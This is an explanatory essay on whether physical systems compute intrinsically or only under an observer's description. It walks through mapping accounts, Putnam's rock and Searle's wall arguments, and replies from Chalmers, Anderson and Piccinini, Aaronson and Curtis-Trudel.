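# Is computing something a physical system does in itself, or a useful way of describing it?

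## What it means to say that a physical system computes

A physical system computes when it carries out a calculation or some other procedure that follows rules. Nobody disputes that pocket calculators and laptops do this. Neuroscientists also apply the word to brains, biologists to single cells and insect colonies, and a few physicists to the whole universe. Philosophers and computing theorists disagree about what such statements mean. Some hold that whether a thing computes is a fact about the thing itself, just as it is a fact that a heart pumps blood. Others hold that "computer" is a description people give to a thing when they find it useful.

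Discussions of this question usually begin by comparing a calculator with a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a salesperson who passes off an ordinary rock as a computer. The buyer should probably get a refund, but it is hard to say exactly what the rock lacks. A computer doesn't need electricity, since people built calculators out of gears long before they built them out of circuits. The rock has moving parts, if atoms count as parts, and it changes in a lawful way, warming in the morning and cooling at night. Its lack of a designer can't disqualify it for anyone who thinks brains compute, since nobody designed brains.

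The answer also matters to scientists who study the brain. According to the computational theory of cognition, the computations a brain performs causally explain behavior. Testing that theory requires knowing what would count as a brain not computing.

### Abstract computation, and the difference between computing and being simulated

Mathematicians define computations without reference to matter. An abstract computation is a set of states together with a rule that fixes which state follows which. For example, a computation might have two states, 0 and 1, and a rule that it switches state at every step. Started in 0, it runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A more complex example is a Turing machine, the imaginary device Alan Turing used in 1936 to make the notion of an algorithm precise, which reads and writes symbols on a tape under a finite list of instructions. A physical system implements an abstract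 computation when it carries that computation out. The puzzle is how an object that has a temperature and a position can stand in this relation to something that has neither.

A computer can simulate a system that does not itself implement a computation. When meteorologists simulate a storm, the computer is computing, not the storm. Likewise, a good computer model of a neuron is no evidence that the neuron computes. The philosopher John Searle made this distinction in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He thought a computer could clearly simulate the brain, because it can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, including the weather and the New York stock market. He treated whether the brain is itself a computer as a separate question. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini disagree with Searle about nearly everything else here, but they also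 distinguish simulation from implementation. In an exchange with a critic on The Brains Blog's *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, they blame confusion of the two for some hasty endorsements of pancomputationalism, the thesis that every physical system computes.

### Mappings

To say that a physical system implements an abstract computation, one needs a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states to abstract ones. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a definition general enough to cover laptops, chemical reactions and brains. They begin with a dynamic system, which consists of a set X of states, a set T of times and a function f. The value f(t, t′, x) is the state the system will be in at time t′ if it is in state x at time t. When no time passes, the state must stay the same, and going from one time to a later one in two stages must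 give the same result as going in one.

An abstract computation is a dynamic system as well, with its own set of states Y and its own function g. The link between the two is an encoding, written φ, which assigns to each abstract state y a set φ(y) of physical states. No two of these sets may overlap. The physical system emulates the abstract one (the word Wolpert and Korbel use for implementation) if, for every abstract state and every pair of times,

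f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

If the physical system starts in any of the states that stand for an abstract state y and is left to run, it will arrive in one of the states that stand for whatever y turns into. Going back from physical states to abstract ones is called decoding.

Suppose a light switch's lever can rest anywhere between 10 and 20 degrees from upright, on the left or on the right. A small motor, which counts as part of the system, presses the switch once a second, so T counts presses. Each press throws the lever to the other side and halves its distance from the 15-degree mark, so a lever resting at 11 degrees on the right goes to 13 on the left and then to 14 on the right. Now take the two-state computation that flips at every step, and let φ(0) be all the resting angles on the left and φ(1) all those on the right. One press moves the lever from any angle on the left to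 somewhere between 12.5 and 17.5 degrees on the right. Those angles all lie inside φ(1), and 1 follows 0 in the abstract computation. The same holds from right to left, and longer runs are only repeated presses, so the condition holds for them too. The switch is a one-bit counter, and its lever shows whether the number of presses so far is odd or even.

Two points from this example also apply to more complex computers. First, the lever has to stay within a set of angles but doesn't have to visit all of them, so a sloppily made switch can perform exactly the same computation as a good one. Second, someone who didn't know the abstract rule could learn it from the switch by setting the lever to any angle that stands for 0, pressing, and decoding the result. Using a calculator involves the same procedure with more states.

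In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an account of implementation that requires little more than this. The simple mapping account, as Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it, holds that a physical system performs a computation if and only if some mapping exists under which the system's changes of state mirror the computation's. Rival accounts add conditions. On the semantic account the states must represent something, and on the mechanistic account the system must have the function of processing states by rules. The simple mapping account is in one respect even weaker than Wolpert and Korbel's definition. Putnam's condition is only that if the system is in a state assigned to 0, it then goes into a state assigned to 1, so states that the system never enters can't count against the mapping. Wolpert and Korbel's function f covers every state in X, including what the lever would have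 done from angles where it never came to rest. Much of the argument about rocks is over whether these counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened, ought to matter.

Even in the stronger version, every physical system emulates some abstract machine. Any system, including a rock, emulates a machine that has only one state and never leaves it, because the whole of X can be assigned to that state. Every system also emulates itself, if Y is a copy of X with one physical state for each abstract state. Some systems can act as a universal Turing machine, whose input consists of a program and some data. Wolpert and Korbel point out that such a system can be regarded as a machine for one particular program if we consider only the starting states that contain that program, and there are infinitely many programs to choose from. Their central question is therefore which set of abstract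 systems a given physical system emulates. The triviality arguments go further and conclude that, if any mapping is allowed, nearly every physical system performs nearly every computation.

Wolpert and Korbel suggest one restriction, which people often impose without stating it. The encoding must not itself carry out the computation. Otherwise, a device that just sits still would satisfy the definition of multiplying two numbers if its operator worked out the product in advance and set a dial to the answer. They propose limiting how hard the encoding and decoding may be to compute, for instance by requiring that a universal Turing machine could do both in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. They offer this as a practical rule and admit that someone studying a computation harder than that may want a more powerful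 encoding.

### Grouping and labelling

A mapping involves two choices that should be kept separate. Grouping determines which physical states count as the same state, as when all the angles on the left of the light switch are grouped together. Labelling determines which symbol each group receives. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that philosophers have tended to bundle together the doubts each choice raises. Swapping the labels on the light switch makes no difference, because the rule "move to the other state" stays the same when 0 and 1 are exchanged. On some devices, though, a swap changes which function the device computes, so that a logic gate that computed AND now computes OR.

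An observer can label the groups of states in any way, but the system's behavior limits which groupings work. Suppose someone puts all the lever's left-hand angles and the right-hand angles up to 12 degrees in group A, and the remaining right-hand angles in group B. Then 11 degrees left and 11 degrees right are both in A. One press moves the lever from 11 left to 13 right, which is in B, but from 11 right to 13 left, which is in A. No rule determines which group follows A, so under this grouping the switch isn't carrying out any computation on A and B. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, states the general condition that states grouped together before a change must be grouped together after it. When a grouping meets this condition, exactly one abstract rule fits the groups, and the person describing the system can't choose that rule. Dehghani adds that the groups must be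 far enough apart that noise doesn't knock the system from one into another. The gap in the middle of the lever's travel provides this separation.

This seems to me-independent physics a fair amount of the job, but not all of it.

The physics determines which groupings yield a rule, but not which of those groupings to use. For the switch, dividing the angles into left and right yields a rule, but so does putting all the angles in one group or giving each angle its own group.

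In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper about consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) emphasise the physical dependencies within a system. They argue that calling a high voltage "1" is a convention, but that the voltage opens the transistor's gate whatever engineers call it. They grant that investigators choose how to group physical states, but reply that experiments can test the choice. When investigators disturb the system, the dependencies they predicted from the grouping either appear or don't. An opponent can accept all of this and still ask why we should prefer one grouping that passes the test over another that also passes.

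Engineers choose an ordinary computer's mapping before they build the machine, and Wolpert and Korbel call such machines constructed computers. A non-constructed computer, such as a cell, a brain or an ant colony, comes without a mapping, so the investigator must infer or impose one. In the Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?* (2026), Wolpert gives the example of a network of chemical reactions, with the starting concentrations as input and the final ones as output. The distinction is not sharp, since Wolpert and Korbel also imagine people finding an alien computer with its instruction manual, which would tell them the mapping of a machine no human built. They also stress that a constructed computer supports many mappings, just as a natural one does. The engineer's blueprint gives us a reason to prefer one of them, but that reason depends on the engineer's purposes, so it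 doesn't apply to cells, which have no engineer.

### Objective and intrinsic

Searle concluded that computing depends on an observer, because symbols exist only relative to someone who treats physical states as symbols. In this respect computing is like money, since a coin is money only because people treat it as money, and unlike the pumping of a heart, which happens whether or not anyone is looking. He thought a stricter definition of computing could probably stop walls and stomachs from counting as computers, but would not solve this deeper problem.

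Searle's contrast between "intrinsic" and "observer-relative" leaves out properties that are objective but not intrinsic. A property is objective if it holds independently of what any observer thinks or wants. It is intrinsic if it holds in virtue of the thing alone, without reference to its surroundings, history or users. Being a moon is objective but not intrinsic, because a rock is a moon only if it orbits a planet, and whether it does so doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Computing might be the same kind of property. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the view that, given the laws of nature, a system's physical structure alone fixes its computational structure, while conceding that most philosophers who work on the question believe the environment matters too. Both sides can hold that computing is objective.

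So an argument that computation is relational doesn't show that it depends on an observer. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) moves quickly from the first claim to the second in its summary of work by Spencer and colleagues, which describes computation as "not an intrinsic property of a system but a relational one" and says the relation is to an external interpreter. The evidence is that one gate computes different functions under different labels. That is a good reason to think the labels depend on observers, but it isn't evidence that the grouping does.

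### Three questions and two views

Williams's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Implementation and Interpretation*, traces much of the disagreement to three questions that philosophers conflate. The first is whether a system computes at all, or how computing systems differ from others. The second is which computation a system performs. The third is under what conditions a physical system implements a computational structure. For the light switch, the lever's behaviour and the formula above answer much of the third question. But they don't determine whether the switch is counting presses or tracking whose turn it is to wash up, which depends on what people have connected it to, or whether a light switch is a computer, which most people would say it isn't.

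Williams argues that theories that appeal to meaning identify which computation a system performs, while theories that appeal to causal structure explain what makes it perform that computation. If so, the two kinds of theory are compatible, and they seem to conflict only when both are read as accounts of whether a system computes. This distinction is helpful, though Williams admits that it treats many philosophers as answering questions they didn't set out to answer. Philosophers who believe that nothing computes unless its states mean something still disagree with those who deny it.

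On the instrumental view, calling a system a computer is a way of describing it, justified by its usefulness for some purpose. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, keeps the simple mapping account, even though it counts almost any physical system as computing, and concludes that physical computation is a "conventional" and not a "natural" kind. A desktop computer differs from a stone in how useful the description is. Because engineers built the desktop to run programs, we can predict its behaviour far better by treating it as running one than by treating it as a lump of matter, while describing a stone this way helps very little. Schweizer also denies that computation requires the right causes. When a person works through a Turing machine with pencil and paper, no row of symbols causes the next, yet the page contains a correct run of the machine. (A realist can answer that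 the computer here is the person together with the page.) The instrumental view still has to explain why some computational descriptions are useful. Schweizer can point to the engineers in the case of the desktop, but nobody engineered a bacterium. If a computational description of a bacterium leads to successful predictions, something about the bacterium must explain the success, and the realist will say the explanation is that it computes.

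Realists hold that some physical systems compute whether or not anyone describes them that way, and that others do not. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, describes the aim as a "robust, objective, non-trivial notion of computation", and reports the worry that cognitive science would lose one of its supports without it. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, try to supply this notion by restricting which mappings between physical and abstract states count. A physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it corresponds to. Kersten (2026), reviewing *The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that usefulness enters their account only as an extra that marks out the strongest cases. A realist needs a criterion whose verdicts could turn out wrong,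 and a reason for choosing it other than that it counts laptops as computing and excludes rocks. The realist must also say which computation a system performs when nobody built it. Kersten notes that the book relies heavily on computer science and engineering and leaves readers wondering how its account fits the way neuroscientists and cognitive scientists build their models.

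## A rock that can be described as running any program

Hilary Putnam, who proposed the simple mapping account in the 1960s, later used it to argue against the view that the mind is a kind of program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he set out to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017). An open system is anything its surroundings can affect, which includes almost everything. A finite automaton is an abstract computation with a finite list of states, like the two-state computation that the light switch carries out. If Putnam was right, a rock carries out that computation and every other computation of its kind. Saying that the brain implements a certain automaton would then not explain thinking, because the rock implements it too.

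Unlike Putnam's argument, an earlier example from Ian Hinckfuss relied on chance. He suggested that a pail of water contains so much microscopic activity that it might happen to match a human being's program for a moment. William Lycan discussed the example in print in 1981.

### Putnam's seven minutes

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the core of the proof before attacking it. Putnam takes a rock and a period of time, from 12:00 to 12:07, and divides the period into seven minutes. He calls a complete physical description of the rock at one instant its maximal state. He assumes that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice, because light and gravity from natural clocks keep altering it. (Chalmers accepts this, and adds that a proof covering only objects that never repeat themselves would still be a strong result.)

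Next, Putnam collects all the maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute and calls the collection s1. He does the same for each of the next six minutes, naming the collections s2 through s7. Because the rock never repeats a state, no two of these collections overlap.

He then picks an automaton. His example alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it must go ABABABA. He puts s1, s3, s5 and s7 into one group, a, and s2, s4 and s6 into another, b, then assigns a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, so under this mapping it has gone through the automaton's whole run.

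The recipe also works for an automaton that goes from A to B to C and then stays in C. Here s1 stands for A, s2 for B, and the other five collections for C. Putnam's argument relies only on the rock never being in the same physical state twice, so it would apply equally to a puddle.

One could object that a and b are not real states, only lists of unrelated conditions joined by "or". Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude states like these. Peter Godfrey-Smith was more hopeful and suggested that the physical states in a group must resemble one another, which would exclude Putnam's groups. Chalmers also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time, because the clock times only pick out which maximal states belong to which group, and after that the groups are fixed.

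Putnam conceded that the result doesn't extend unchanged to automata with inputs and outputs, since nobody can assign those as freely as internal states. He argued instead that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way. On Putnam's argument, the first machine also implements the prime-tester, so there would be no difference between working something out and merely behaving as if one had.

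### Searle's wall, and a different argument

Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a much less formal argument. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because somewhere in the wall the molecules were moving in a pattern with the same structure as the program. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle offered no proof, but Copeland (1996) supplied one in *What is computation?* and called the result Searle's theorem, although he thinks the conclusion depends on illegitimate mappings.

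In the same pages of his lecture, Searle also argued that symbols need an observer, which he summed up by saying that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. He thought this argument went deeper. He compared computers with carburettors, which people can make out of brass or steel but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor must have a particular physical effect. Yet the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had imagined a group of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. Searle took this as a sign that a computer is defined by the symbols someone assigns to it, and that its physics matters only in allowing that assignment.

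The wall argument and the syntax argument are easy to confuse, but they succeed or fail separately. According to the wall argument, mappings are so easy to find that everything computes everything. A stricter definition of implementation could defeat it, as Searle admitted. The syntax argument would survive even if only one object, under only one mapping, implemented WordStar. Searle allows that scientists might discover a pattern of events in his brain that matches a text-editing program step for step, but he denies that they would have discovered the brain computing. Similarly, he argues, we might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but none would function as a chair until somebody used it or regarded it as one. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, also separates the two arguments and treats the syntax argument as more fundamental. He finds its terms problematic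 but keeps a version of it, on which devices are digital computers because some person has labelled their internal states. On his view, they literally compute, but not intrinsically.

Searle's chair example assumes what he needs to show. A chair is for sitting on, so nothing functions as a chair without sitters, but Searle agrees that a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone observes it. Realists and their opponents disagree about whether computing is like being a chair or like pumping blood. Searle considers the realist proposal to drop symbols and speak only of distinct physical states and the transitions between them. He replies that a state still counts as computational only relative to a role that someone assigns it. But that restates his view, and a realist who thinks the transitions themselves settle the role has no reason to accept it. The realist does need an account of transitions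 that a rock fails to satisfy, because otherwise the physical facts the realist relies on would be true of everything.

### Transitions that never happened

The most influential answer to Putnam is that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. Ned Block gives an example in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. An exclusive-or gate takes two inputs and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose we decide that two features of Searle's wall at one moment are a 0 and a 1, and that a feature of the wall a moment later is a 1. The wall has then produced the right answer for one of the four possible pairs of inputs. But for the wall to be an exclusive-or gate, it must also be true that if the input 1 had been a 0, the answer would have been 0. Block concludes that what a thing computes is partly, but not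 totally, up to us.

Chalmers applies the same thought to Putnam's rock and objects that even the transitions it did make were unreliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam had argued that state a causes the rock to go into b, since an all-knowing being could calculate the change from the laws of nature. But this being is also given information about the rock's surroundings during the following minute. Chalmers says this makes the conclusion no more interesting than the observation that if we fix what happens next, what happens next is fixed.

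Putnam's method also leaves out transitions the rock never makes. Suppose an automaton has four states, where A and B alternate and so do C and D. Started in A, it never reaches C. The method assigns the rock's physical states to A and B and leaves C and D without any. Putnam might reply that the rule "if the rock is in C, it goes to D" still holds, because the rock is never in C and formal logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. Chalmers requires the rule to hold as the law of gravity does, so that anything in C would go to D, however it got there. Putnam has reproduced what Chalmers calls a trace, the list of states an automaton goes through on one run, rather than the automaton itself.

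Putnam had anticipated some of this and replied that counterfactuals are vague, because on the leading analysis their truth depends on which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one. I think Chalmers answers this well, because his requirement doesn't depend on similarity. It covers all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in the given state.

Copeland's own objection concerns the order of the steps. Someone with a genuine computational description first identifies the system's states, then fixes the mapping, and then uses the computation to work out what the system will do. Putnam chooses the computation first and divides the rock's history to fit it. Fitting a mapping to past behaviour isn't always wrong, since anyone deciphering an unfamiliar machine starts from records of what it has already done. But a decipherer can then test the mapping on the machine's next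 run. Putnam can't test his, because he assumes the rock never returns to any of the states he grouped, so his mapping gives no predictions from 12:07 onwards.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to get round these objections. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that runs reliably through a series of different states whatever happens around it, perhaps by radioactive decay. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is put, such as a scratch that could have been in one place or another. In the state [3, 2], the clock is at its third tick and the dial is in position 2.

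In the four-state automaton, odd ticks can stand for A and even ticks for B when the dial is in position 1, and for C and D when it is in position 2. All four states then have physical counterparts. If the dial had been in position 2, the rock would have run through C, D, C, D, and a passing cloud would have made no difference. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, given enough dial positions and a clock that never runs out of ticks. So a rock with a clock and a dial implements every such automaton, even under Chalmers's stricter definition.

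Chalmers accepts this result but attributes it to the simple structure of automata without inputs, which can only follow one or a few sequences of states, each ending in a loop. A wind-up toy could follow the same sequence as a person does over a whole life, but it would not be thinking, because it could not have done anything else.

An automaton with inputs can branch, while a clock ticks on regardless of what it receives. But a cleverer mapping still works if the system has an input memory, a part that, like a video camera, ends up in a different state for every possible series of inputs. The mapping can then assign to each recording whatever state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. So a machine that always prints 0, once given a camera and a dial, implements a machine that tests for primes. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it. Requiring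 the right counterfactuals rules out the bare rock, but it doesn't by itself rule out every mapping that seems like cheating.

### Automata with many parts

Chalmers's remedy is to divide an automaton's state into parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, one for each part, and a rule specifies how each part's next value depends on the input and the current values of the parts. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and every possible combination of values would lead to the next state the rule requires.

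This condition is much harder to satisfy by accident. Suppose an object has three parts with two positions each, which makes eight arrangements, and each arrangement is equally likely to lead to any of the eight. The object can then behave in 8⁸, or 16,777,216, ways. An observer who may label whole arrangements freely has 40,320 possible labellings, so the chance that one of them makes the object obey a given eight-state rule is at most about 1 in 400. An observer who must label part by part has six ways to assign parts to roles and eight ways to choose which position of each part counts as 0. That gives 48 labellings and a chance of at most about 1 in 350,000. With ten parts, the chance is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. A ten-part automaton has 1,024 states, each with a transition that must hold, whereas Putnam's seven-minute run contains only six transitions.

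Real rocks don't behave at random, and they have vastly more than eight states, so an observer has more freedom to group them. Chalmers therefore asks what it would take to fake an implementation through grouping as well. Each part would have to record the previous state of every part, because its next value may depend on any of them. With three parts, each record becomes three times as long at every step. After 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length. An automaton complex enough to model a brain would have many more parts, and its fake implementation would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

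This is a strong answer to the rock argument, though Chalmers admits that it leaves problems unsolved. Those enormous fake implementations still satisfy the definition, and he suspects that a better one would require a uniform mechanism behind each transition. The requirement of separate regions is also too strict for ordinary computers, which often move the same data around in memory. But if he dropped that requirement altogether, the parts would become mere ways of describing the whole, and the old tricks would work again.

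Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a more modest claim than Putnam's, namely that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers's reply does not refute this, and he grants as much about Putnam's rock. Whether a trace is enough depends on what we want from computation. A trace is useless to someone who wants answers to new questions, but Bishop's claim is awkward for anyone who believes both that conscious experience depends on computation and that it depends only on what actually happens in the brain.

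### What still computes

Chalmers accepts that rocks compute something. Everything implements the one-state automaton, and most systems also implement some automaton with two states. He thinks a system can implement many automata at once, and that this is not a problem because each claim of implementation is true or false regardless of who makes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position limited pancomputationalism, the view that everything performs one or a few computations. Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that everything performs every computation, or at least a great many unrelated ones. The claim that the brain runs a certain program tells us nothing about the brain if every object runs every program, but it may well be false if every object runs only some.

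Searle reaches pancomputationalism through free interpretation, while others reason that computation is causal structure and everything has causal structure. A third argument is that if computing is the processing of representations, and any state that carries information is a representation, then everything that carries information computes. Some physicists hold that the universe itself is a computer. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update according to their neighbours' states, which would require space, time and every physical quantity to come in discrete steps. Later versions replace the cells with quantum bits. There is little positive evidence for the classical version, and the quantum version may be ordinary quantum mechanics in different words. Neither version would support Putnam's claim that each rock follows every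 program, since it would show only that the universe as a whole follows one.

Campbell and Yang note in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that critics usually take limited pancomputationalism to trivialise the idea of computing, because the counterfactual account implies that every deterministic system computes some function. Its defenders can reply that the informative claim is what a system computes, since a rock and a laptop both compute but compute different things. This seems right, but it gives up hope of drawing a line between computers and other things, and engineers who work hard to make a machine compute reliably seem to be making something that falls on one side of such a line.

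### A rock warming in the sun

Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account attempts to distinguish systems that compute from those, like the rock, that can merely be described as computing. It requires that every value of every variable in the computation have corresponding physical states, that the physical transitions match the computational ones, and that the physical state reveal neither more nor less than the computational one. The third condition does the most to exclude the rock.

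A rock warms up in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through 0101, like a device that flips a bit at each step. But someone who knows that the rock is at T+2 knows that it is at the second 0, while someone who knows only that the bit is 0 can't tell which 0 it is. The mapping fails because the temperature provides more information than the computational state: two bits rather than one, if all four temperatures are equally likely. It also fails on the counterfactual account, because a rock at T in the evening would cool down instead of warming to T+1.

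Unlike the other replies, this condition reflects the fact that when a bit returns to 0, the system is supposed to return to its earlier state. The rock never does, so T and T+2 are the same state only in the description. The same test excludes Putnam's groups, because anyone who knows that the rock is in s5 knows that four minutes have passed. It also excludes the clock and dial, because the clock reading reveals the number of steps.

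Read strictly, though, the condition may exclude too much. The lever of the motorised light switch gets closer to its 15-degree mark with every press, so someone who knows its starting angle can work out the number of presses from its present angle. A laptop that warms up as it runs carries a similar record. Anderson and Piccinini can say that the laptop's warmth is not among the states that stand for its bits. This is harder to say of the lever, because its angle is what stands for 0 or 1. Perhaps a real lever has enough play to blur the record, or perhaps the switch is a poorer example of a computer than it seemed.

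The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who favours the mechanistic account, has raised several doubts. He doubts that a critic could defend unwanted mappings by declaring awkward states irrelevant, since leaving states out could break the match in information. But he suggests that irrelevant states might help explain how one system can seem to perform several computations at once. Anderson and Piccinini answer that their account already covers such cases. One computation can be embedded in another, so that a physical variable matters to the larger computation but not to the smaller one. The system implements both as long as each passes the test on information.

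Miłkowski also worries about their requirement that a computer be usable, because a mechanism too large for any agent to manage would fail it. They reply that only what they call strong descriptions require usability, and that an unusable system can still compute robustly. He also complains that nothing in the account requires computation to be independent of its physical medium, which makes this traditional requirement look redundant. They answer that computations are methods for solving mathematical problems, which don't specify a medium, and that a medium matters only when something implements them. These answers keep the account consistent, but they also show how much it depends on the information condition. The verdict on rocks gives a critic who doubts that condition no independent argument for it.

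### One machine, every program

None of these restrictions prevents a system from having many computational descriptions. Wolpert and Korbel prove that any system able to act as a universal Turing machine has infinitely many.

Each state in one set of the system's states, A, stands for a pair (p, x) of a program and some data, and each state in another set, B, stands for a result. Whenever the system starts in the state for (p, x), the first state in B that it reaches is the one for the result of running p on x. We can keep only the states in A that pair a sorting program with a list, and let each of them stand for the list alone. Under this new mapping, the system is a sorting machine, because it starts in the state for a list and reaches the state for the sorted list. The same step works for any other program.

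Wolpert and Korbel's system would have sorted any list, so it passes the counterfactual test that Putnam's rock fails. But this doesn't mean the system is running every program at once. If it starts with a chess program, the sorting mapping assigns nothing to that starting state. The proof shows what the system would do from various starting states, much as one might say that a laptop can run any program. The proof also requires the system to have infinitely many distinguishable states. It compares only the starting and finishing states, though Wolpert and Korbel say that with more work the result extends to the steps in between.

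### How much work the mapping may do

Another defect of Putnam's mapping is that the rock contributes nothing to the computation. The person drawing up the groups must already have run the automaton for four steps to know which state the fourth minute should stand for. The problem is worse with the prime-tester, because someone has to test every number for primality to say what each recording means.

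Wolpert and Korbel's polynomial-time limit on encodings is meant to exclude such cases, but it is too loose to exclude even the case that worries them, an operator who multiplies in advance and sets a dial to the answer. Multiplying two 200-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about 40,000 single-digit multiplications, and that count grows only as the square of the number of digits. An operator can therefore do all of the multiplication within polynomial time and leave none for the dial.

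The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a better version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable way to translate chess positions into its states and its later states back into moves. He argues that the claim has content only if the translation is too weak to play chess by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, another plays equally well without it, in about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess. Aaronson's test compares what the translator can do with and without the object, so it deals with the dial too. Millhouse proposes preferring the mapping that a shorter program can express. This penalises mappings that amount to long lists of special cases, but it is less clear that it stops simple ones, since "odd minutes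 are A and even minutes are B" is a very short rule for reading a clock on the wall.

Aaronson regards his test as independent of observers, and there is a good case for this. Whether a weak translator could play chess without the waterfall is a mathematical question, and nobody's opinion or purpose affects the answer. But someone has to decide how weak the translator must be. Wolpert and Korbel leave that to the investigator. Anderson and Piccinini also forbid users to do part of the computing outside the system, but only in their account of usable computers. A second problem is that measures such as polynomial time describe how effort grows as inputs get longer. A particular rock, observed for seven minutes, deals with a fixed number of cases, and a finite table could handle them in hardly any time. To apply the limit to the rock, we have to imagine a series of ever larger rocks, and it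 isn't obvious which series is the right one.

So the limit is a fact about a system together with whatever supplies its inputs and reads its outputs. For a laptop those are people, and we can ask how much of the processing they do. For a cell they are the surroundings that deliver chemical signals to it and the other cells that respond to what it releases. Biologists can investigate by experiment how much processing happens before a signal arrives and how much happens after the response leaves. In the cell's case the limit is objective and doesn't depend on anyone having a use for the cell, but it isn't intrinsic to the cell, because it also depends on the surroundings.

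## Counting a deck of cards

Chalmers, Copeland, and Anderson and Piccinini all answer Putnam by rejecting the mappings he relies on. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, accepts every mapping and denies that this does any harm. He starts from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege in 1884. If you hand someone a stone and ask for its weight, they know what to find out, but if you hand them a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, they don't, because you might mean the cards, the complete packs, or the points in a game of skat. The same pile is fifty-two cards and one pack. Frege called the choice of what makes a complete pack "an arbitrary decision, in which the pile of playing cards has no say".

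Curtis-Trudel uses this to parody Putnam's argument. Counting half-cards gives 104, and counting quarter-cards gives 208. With some ingenuity, a person could divide the pile in a way that gives almost any number. Curtis-Trudel calls this result pancardinalism, and nobody concludes from it that counting is pointless. Someone who asks how many cards are in the pile has settled what to count, so 52 is right and 51 is wrong. The other counts are also true, but they are answers to different questions.

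He treats implementation the same way. A physical system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which consists of a grouping and a labelling. Putnam's recipe makes a new scheme for each automaton, so he never produced a single scheme under which the rock runs them all. Once someone has fixed a scheme, we have to observe a system to find out whether it carries out a given computation.

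People also have reasons for the schemes they choose. Chip designers put voltages near 0 in one group and voltages near 2 or 3 in another and ignore the rest, because they build their circuits to settle at those levels. Nobody knows the best scheme for a brain in advance, but behaviour and anatomy narrow the choice. A scheme for studying vision will refer to neurons and their firing rates. Under such a scheme a rock computes nothing, because it has no neurons, and a healthy visual system probably computes something that an injured one doesn't. That difference can help explain why healthy people understand what they see better.

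If the best scheme for laptops mentions only electrical properties and the best scheme for brains mentions chemical ones, then brains don't compute under the laptop scheme, and laptops don't compute under the brain scheme. Curtis-Trudel accepts this consequence and replies that researchers need only sort systems correctly for the purpose at hand. His reply is hard to reconcile with the computational theory of cognition, which interests people largely because it claims that brains and computers have something in common. Its defenders need a scheme that covers both, and neither chip design nor neuroscience alone gives them a reason to choose such a scheme.

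### Choosing the number first

Suppose a conjuror announces that a pile of cards contains seven things, cuts it into seven heaps and counts them. The count is true, but the audience learns nothing about the pile, because the conjuror chose the division to produce that number. Putnam uses the same trick when he groups the rock's states. Curtis-Trudel thinks that even here, once the labelling is fixed, we can predict that the rock will be in A next if it is in B now. Copeland's objection still applies, though, because the grouping covers only the minutes it was fitted to.

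In his own reconstruction of the argument, he takes any automaton, divides the rock's states into as many groups as the automaton has states, and pairs each group with one automaton state. He then declares that group p "leads to" group q whenever the automaton goes from p's partner to q's partner. The groups now copy the automaton perfectly, but the only fact used about the rock is that it has enough states. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928, arguing that to say some relation or other gives a set of things a certain structure is to say hardly more than how many things there are. Schweizer notes that Copeland's proof about Searle's wall makes essentially the same point.

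The remedy is to specify the relation, as Chalmers does when he requires that any state in p would go to some state in q by physical law. Counting needs no such requirement, because the number of cards in a deck doesn't depend on what the cards do. So true counts are much easier to find than true computations. Curtis-Trudel could drop his concession that everything computes everything and keep his main point, that context selects among the descriptions that are true of a system.

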